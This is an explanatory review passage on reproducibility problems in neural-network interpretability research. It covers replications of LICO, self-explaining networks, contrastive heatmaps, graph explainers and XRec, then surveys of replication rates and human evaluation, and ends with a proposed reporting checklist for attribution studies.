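LICO did not improve accuracy on any dataset, and having more classes did not help. Fletcher and colleagues write that it lowered accuracy "across the board", but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. The only clear evidence of harm is the 10-point loss with 2,500 images.

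They scored the maps from Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, and RISE (which hides random parts of the image) by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. The networks without LICO did better in 9 of 11 comparisons. But these scores depend on the class probability, so they can change just because one network is less confident. On ImageNet, LICO lowered the insertion score for Grad-CAM++ from 29.9 to 23.8, which is worse, but also lowered the deletion score from 7.5 to 5.0, which is better. Lower probabilities throughout would produce the same pattern. Comparing the maps with hand-drawn object outlines avoids this problem, and the Grad-CAM maps were also worse with LICO on this measure (intersection over union of 0.141, against 0.185 without it).

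Fletcher and colleagues partly reproduced one result. Lei and colleagues had found that $L_{MM}$ alone raises accuracy and $L_{OT}$ alone lowers it, and Fletcher and colleagues saw roughly the same on the full datasets. But Lei and colleagues got their best results with both terms, whereas in the replication the combination was always less accurate than $L_{MM}$ alone.

The released code for $L_{OT}$ did not match the paper. It reduced each class description to a single vector, so every feature map had to pair with that vector and there was no choice of pairing left to optimise. Fletcher and colleagues tried the released version and also wrote their own from the paper's description, but neither produced the published gains. The released code also lacked the training loop and $L_{MM}$, and the original authors did not answer questions sent over more than four weeks.

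Fletcher and colleagues also suspected a flaw in $L_{MM}$, which compares two tables of similarities between the $B$ images in a batch. Each entry has the form

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{-D_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{s=1}^{B}e^{-D_{is}/\tau}},$$

where $D_{ij}$ is a distance and $\tau$ a number that the network learns. If $\tau$ grows very large, every entry in both tables approaches $1/B$ and $L_{MM}$ falls to zero without aligning anything. Yet fixing $\tau$ at 1 on CIFAR-10 hardly changed accuracy (93.4%, against 93.5% with a learned value), so this flaw probably does not explain the failure.

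The replication also has gaps. It identifies the ImageNet network as ResNet-18 in one place and ResNet-50 in another, and Fletcher and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation may differ from the original. They conclude only that nobody can reproduce the paper from the material now available, not that LICO doesn't work.

### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed self-explaining neural networks to supply an explanation with every prediction. The network summarises the input as a few concepts $h_i(x)$, which for a handwritten digit might be slant or roundness, and then computes

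$$f(x)=\sum_i\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x).$$

The explanation lists each concept with its contribution, $\theta_ih_i$. Unlike the weights of a linear model, the weights $\theta_i$ depend on the input and can change quickly. If $h(x)=x$ and $\theta(x)=x$, the weight at $x=3$ is 3, although the output $x^2$ rises at a rate of 6. A robustness penalty during training pushes the weights towards the true rates of change.

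Aman Hussain, Chris Hoenes, Ivan Bardarov and a fellow student rebuilt the method from the paper, because the only public code was unofficial and seemed to contain a major bug. Their review, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, describes three results:

- **Accuracy held.** It was similar to the published figures on MNIST and on COMPAS, a table of data about criminal defendants. Both datasets are easy, so this does not show that such networks can match the best ordinary ones.
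- **The cost of robustness held only in direction.** A stronger penalty lowered accuracy, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had reported, but by much more.
- **The explanations did not hold up.** The students had difficulty finding an example that made sense, and such examples were not typical.

Part of the trouble is that the method presents a concept by showing the images that activate it most. The images that activate it least would suggest a different meaning. A concept can also mix several properties, such as thickness and roundness. The students tried a concept learner designed to separate such properties, but the concepts still overlapped.

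They judged the explanations by looking at examples and did not count how many made sense, so their judgement is weaker evidence than the accuracy results. They warn against calling the original findings invalid on this basis.

### Contrastive heatmaps

A third replication reproduced a paper's numbers but not its pictures. Wang and Wang proposed in 2022 to explain why a network chose class $t$ over the alternatives by subtracting the other classes' maps:

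$$\phi^t-\sum_{s\ne t}\alpha_s\phi^s,\qquad \alpha_s=\frac{p_s}{1-p_t},$$

where $\phi^s$ is the map for the logit of class $s$ and $p_s$ is its probability. For plain gradients, this is the gradient of the probability divided by $p_t(1-p_t)$. A user can therefore get the same map, apart from its scale, by explaining the probability instead of the logit.

In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) first changed the pixels of ImageNet photographs slightly, in the direction given by each map. On nine networks, changes that followed the contrastive maps raised the class probability and the accuracy, while changes that followed ordinary gradients mainly raised the logit, as Wang and Wang had found. To reproduce this result, they had to correct an equation. They also learned from Wang and Wang that the largest change per pixel had been 0.003,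 not the published 0.001.

Eriksson and colleagues then took photographs for which VGG-16 assigned substantial probability to two bird species, and blurred everything except the regions that a map marked as positive. The less likely species' share of the two species' combined probability rose from 0.288 to 0.759 with contrastive Grad-CAM maps for that species, but only to 0.461 with ordinary Grad-CAM. These results closely matched the original ones. But they point out that a method that explains the probability has a built-in advantage in a test that measures it. Contrastive Grad-CAM's advantage over ordinary Grad-CAM also nearly disappeared on photographs where one species was much more probable than the other.

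Wang and Wang had described ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps as mostly positive, but in the replication the negative areas were larger in every example shown. Eriksson and colleagues could not trace the cause because the original paper does not explain how Wang and Wang drew their maps. The paper also does not mention that the VGG-16 used batch normalisation, which the replicators discovered in a separate code repository.

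They then tested whether the method extends to a vision transformer, ViT-B-16. Grad-CAM applied to a grid of tokens mostly gave maps that seemed unrelated to the image, and the few good examples came from layers picked to suit each image. Gradient-weighted attention rollout worked better in a comparison made only by eye, highlighting the rice or the noodles in a photograph depending on the class.

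### Graph explainers and written explanations

Explainers for graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules as points joined by links, have similar problems. *LogicXGNN* (2025) compares a new method with GLGExplainer, which builds general rules from the local explanations of another method, PGExplainer. GLGExplainer's public code included ready-made local explanations but not the program that generates them, so it could not run on new datasets. After supplying the missing code with guidance from GLGExplainer's authors, the researchers found that explanations from both GLGExplainer and PGExplainer depended heavily on the settings and random seeds. The researchers had an interest in showing that a competing method was weak, but GLGExplainer's authors also acknowledged the instability.

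Sometimes a careful reading reveals a problem before anyone reruns the code. XRec uses a language model to explain product recommendations, and its developers reported that it consistently beat four earlier systems. Mishra, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "XRec"*, reproduced part of this result but found that XRec did not win on every measure. The original results already showed one exception on book recommendations, where an earlier system scored 0.428 on a measure of similarity to reference texts and XRec scored 0.419.

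### Replication rates in AI research

Other areas of AI research have these difficulties too. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight that needed unavailable data or special hardware, then spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22 without contacting the authors.

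| Material available | Papers | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

They reproduced half of the papers at least in part. The rate was 86% for papers with code and data, but only 33% for those with data alone. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 42% to nearly 100% with code and data and from 12% to 62% with data alone. If code made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The standard for partial reproduction was also lenient, because one matching experiment was enough.

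Problems with data were the most serious. In five cases the dataset online did not match the one described, and in four the paper did not specify the split between training and test data. None of these replications succeeded. By contrast, all four studies with unspecified random seeds were at least partly reproducible. This does not show that seeds are unimportant, because the team counted missing seeds as a fault in the shared code, and replications with shared code usually succeeded anyway.

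Help from the original authors can matter as much as code. Gundersen and colleagues cite an earlier project by Edward Raff, who tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers. He succeeded with 63.5% of them, and the rate rose to 84% after contact with the authors. Authors who reply may also have written clearer papers, which could explain part of the increase. Still, one reply gave Eriksson and colleagues the correct pixel limit. Fletcher and colleagues never found out which version of $L_{OT}$ had produced the published results.

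### Which papers people repeat

The interpretability replications do not provide a comparable success rate, because the papers are not a random sample. Many of the replications come from courses and challenges. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues, 2021) describes one such course at the University of Amsterdam, where the LICO and XRec replicators also worked. About 150 students a year choose from 10 to 15 papers. The teachers select papers that have at least one public dataset, use experiments that fit on a single graphics processor, and can be rebuilt by three or four students in a month. In 2021, the course produced 9 of the 23 reports accepted by an international reproducibility challenge.

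This selection can bias the results in either direction. It excludes papers with private data or very large models, which are probably harder to reproduce, but students with a month to work may fail where a specialist would succeed. Several groups also work on the same paper, so a published report may be one of several attempts. The replications therefore illustrate how a study can fail to reproduce, but they can't be used to estimate the share of interpretability papers that would fail.

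### Intuition and selected examples

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) suggest how weak claims survive until someone tries to repeat them. A picture that fits people's intuition gives a feeling of understanding whether or not it describes the network. Researchers then skip the steps that could prove them wrong: stating a prediction, measuring it over many cases and testing whether people understand the network better.

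People find edges meaningful, so a saliency map that mostly traces edges looks right even if it has little to do with the model. Searching for a single unit's ideal input can also mislead. If the unit responds to random visual noise, the search may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the unit.

Selecting examples makes this worse. If a method gives a convincing map for only one image in 20, a researcher who tries 200 images will get about ten convincing maps, enough to fill a figure. This could explain why the students struggled to match the sensible examples in a paper on self-explaining networks.

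Leavitt and Morcos recommend making predictions that could fail, and show how to improve a weak one. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" is too vague to test. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable, but finding some would not show that the network needs them. A better version is that disabling neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis that the network represents curves by combinations of neurons, in which case disabling those combinations would do more damage.

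A saliency study can do the same. Almost any result would fit the claim that "the map shows that the network looks at the lung", so a researcher could predict that blurring the top 10% of pixels will lower the pneumonia logit more than blurring equally large random patches, and report how often it does over the whole test set.

The paper is based on case studies, so it does not show how common these habits are. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, found that one in three evaluated its method using only anecdotal evidence.

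### Tests with people

Many researchers say their explanations help people, but few appear to test this. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 mentioned some kind of test or feedback involving people in the title or abstract. The team read those 253 and confirmed a human evaluation in 128, or 0.7% of the total.

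That figure is probably much too low. The search included phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but omitted "user study", a very common term. It also missed tests described only in the body of a paper. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. However, the review of 300 conference papers found that one in five had evaluated a method with users. The two samples differ, but the contrast suggests that 0.7% is better read as a minimum than as an estimate for the field.

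The quality of the tests is a separate concern. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report the number of participants, and some tested little more than whether people found the method explainable. A more informative test measures whether people can predict the network's behaviour. Leavitt and Morcos cite two such studies. In one, saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about images, and in the other they helped only slightly.

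### A reporting checklist

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist for studies that use attribution methods. It has ten items:

1. The model, its training data and the exact output explained.
2. What counts as a feature, and how the researchers processed the map for display.
3. The baseline.
4. How the method represents absent features or alters the input.
5. The path or sampling scheme.
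6. The mathematical properties that the method has and lacks.
7. The number of steps or samples, the approximation error and any random seeds.
8. The result of a randomisation test.
9. At least one score for faithfulness and one for stability.
10. Known failures that could affect this study.

The table fills in the most important items for a fictional study that applies Integrated Gradients to a ResNet-50 trained to detect pneumonia.

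| Item | Weak entry | Adequate entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | "We explain a ResNet-50." | Pneumonia logit, before the conversion to a probability; trained weights and a list of training and test patients online |
| 2. Features and display | "Red areas are important." | Signed pixel scores, summed over colour channels; red for positive, blue for negative; same colour scale for all images |
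| 3. Baseline | "We use the standard baseline." | The same X-ray after Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 30 pixels, applied before normalisation |
| 7. Approximation | "Default settings." | 200 steps, gradient at the middle of each; attributions add up to the change in the logit within 1% on every test image |
| 8. Randomisation test | "The method passes sanity checks." | All layers randomised with ten seeds; mean signed Spearman correlation with the original maps 0.04 over 500 images; an edge detector for comparison |
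| 9. Faithfulness and stability | "The maps match medical knowledge." | Blurring the top 10% of pixels lowers the logit more than blurring random patches on 83% of images; agreement between ten retrained models reported for each image |
| 10. Known failures | No entry | The blurred baseline gives little credit to large, even areas, so the map may miss uniform cloudiness in the lung |

The other items can be reported briefly here. The path is straight, the method compares each image with one fixed reference, and it satisfies completeness and implementation invariance. Item 4 would be among the most important in a SHAP study.

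Sarpong and Commey's own example, for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50, lacks necessary detail in places. For item 8, they record a pass without naming the similarity measure or the threshold, although changing either can reverse the verdict. For item 9, they give an insertion score of 0.74 but no score for a random map, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.74 is good.

The replications offer a way to judge the checklist. Item 2 would have required Wang and Wang to explain how they drew their heatmaps, and item 1 would have required them to mention the batch normalisation. But no item requires authors to release code, and missing code was the most serious gap in the LICO study. Conferences ask for code and data in their checklists, though Gundersen and colleagues found that the checklists they reviewed do not make sharing compulsory.

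Sarpong and Commey present the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and it covers only attributions for individual predictions. Authors who use it should also report the name and version of their software, since libraries can give different results for the same method, and link to the code that produced each figure. They should state how they chose the images they show, preferably at random, and label any hand-picked examples. A paper that claims the maps help doctors should report who took part in the test, what the doctors had to predict, and how well they did without the maps.
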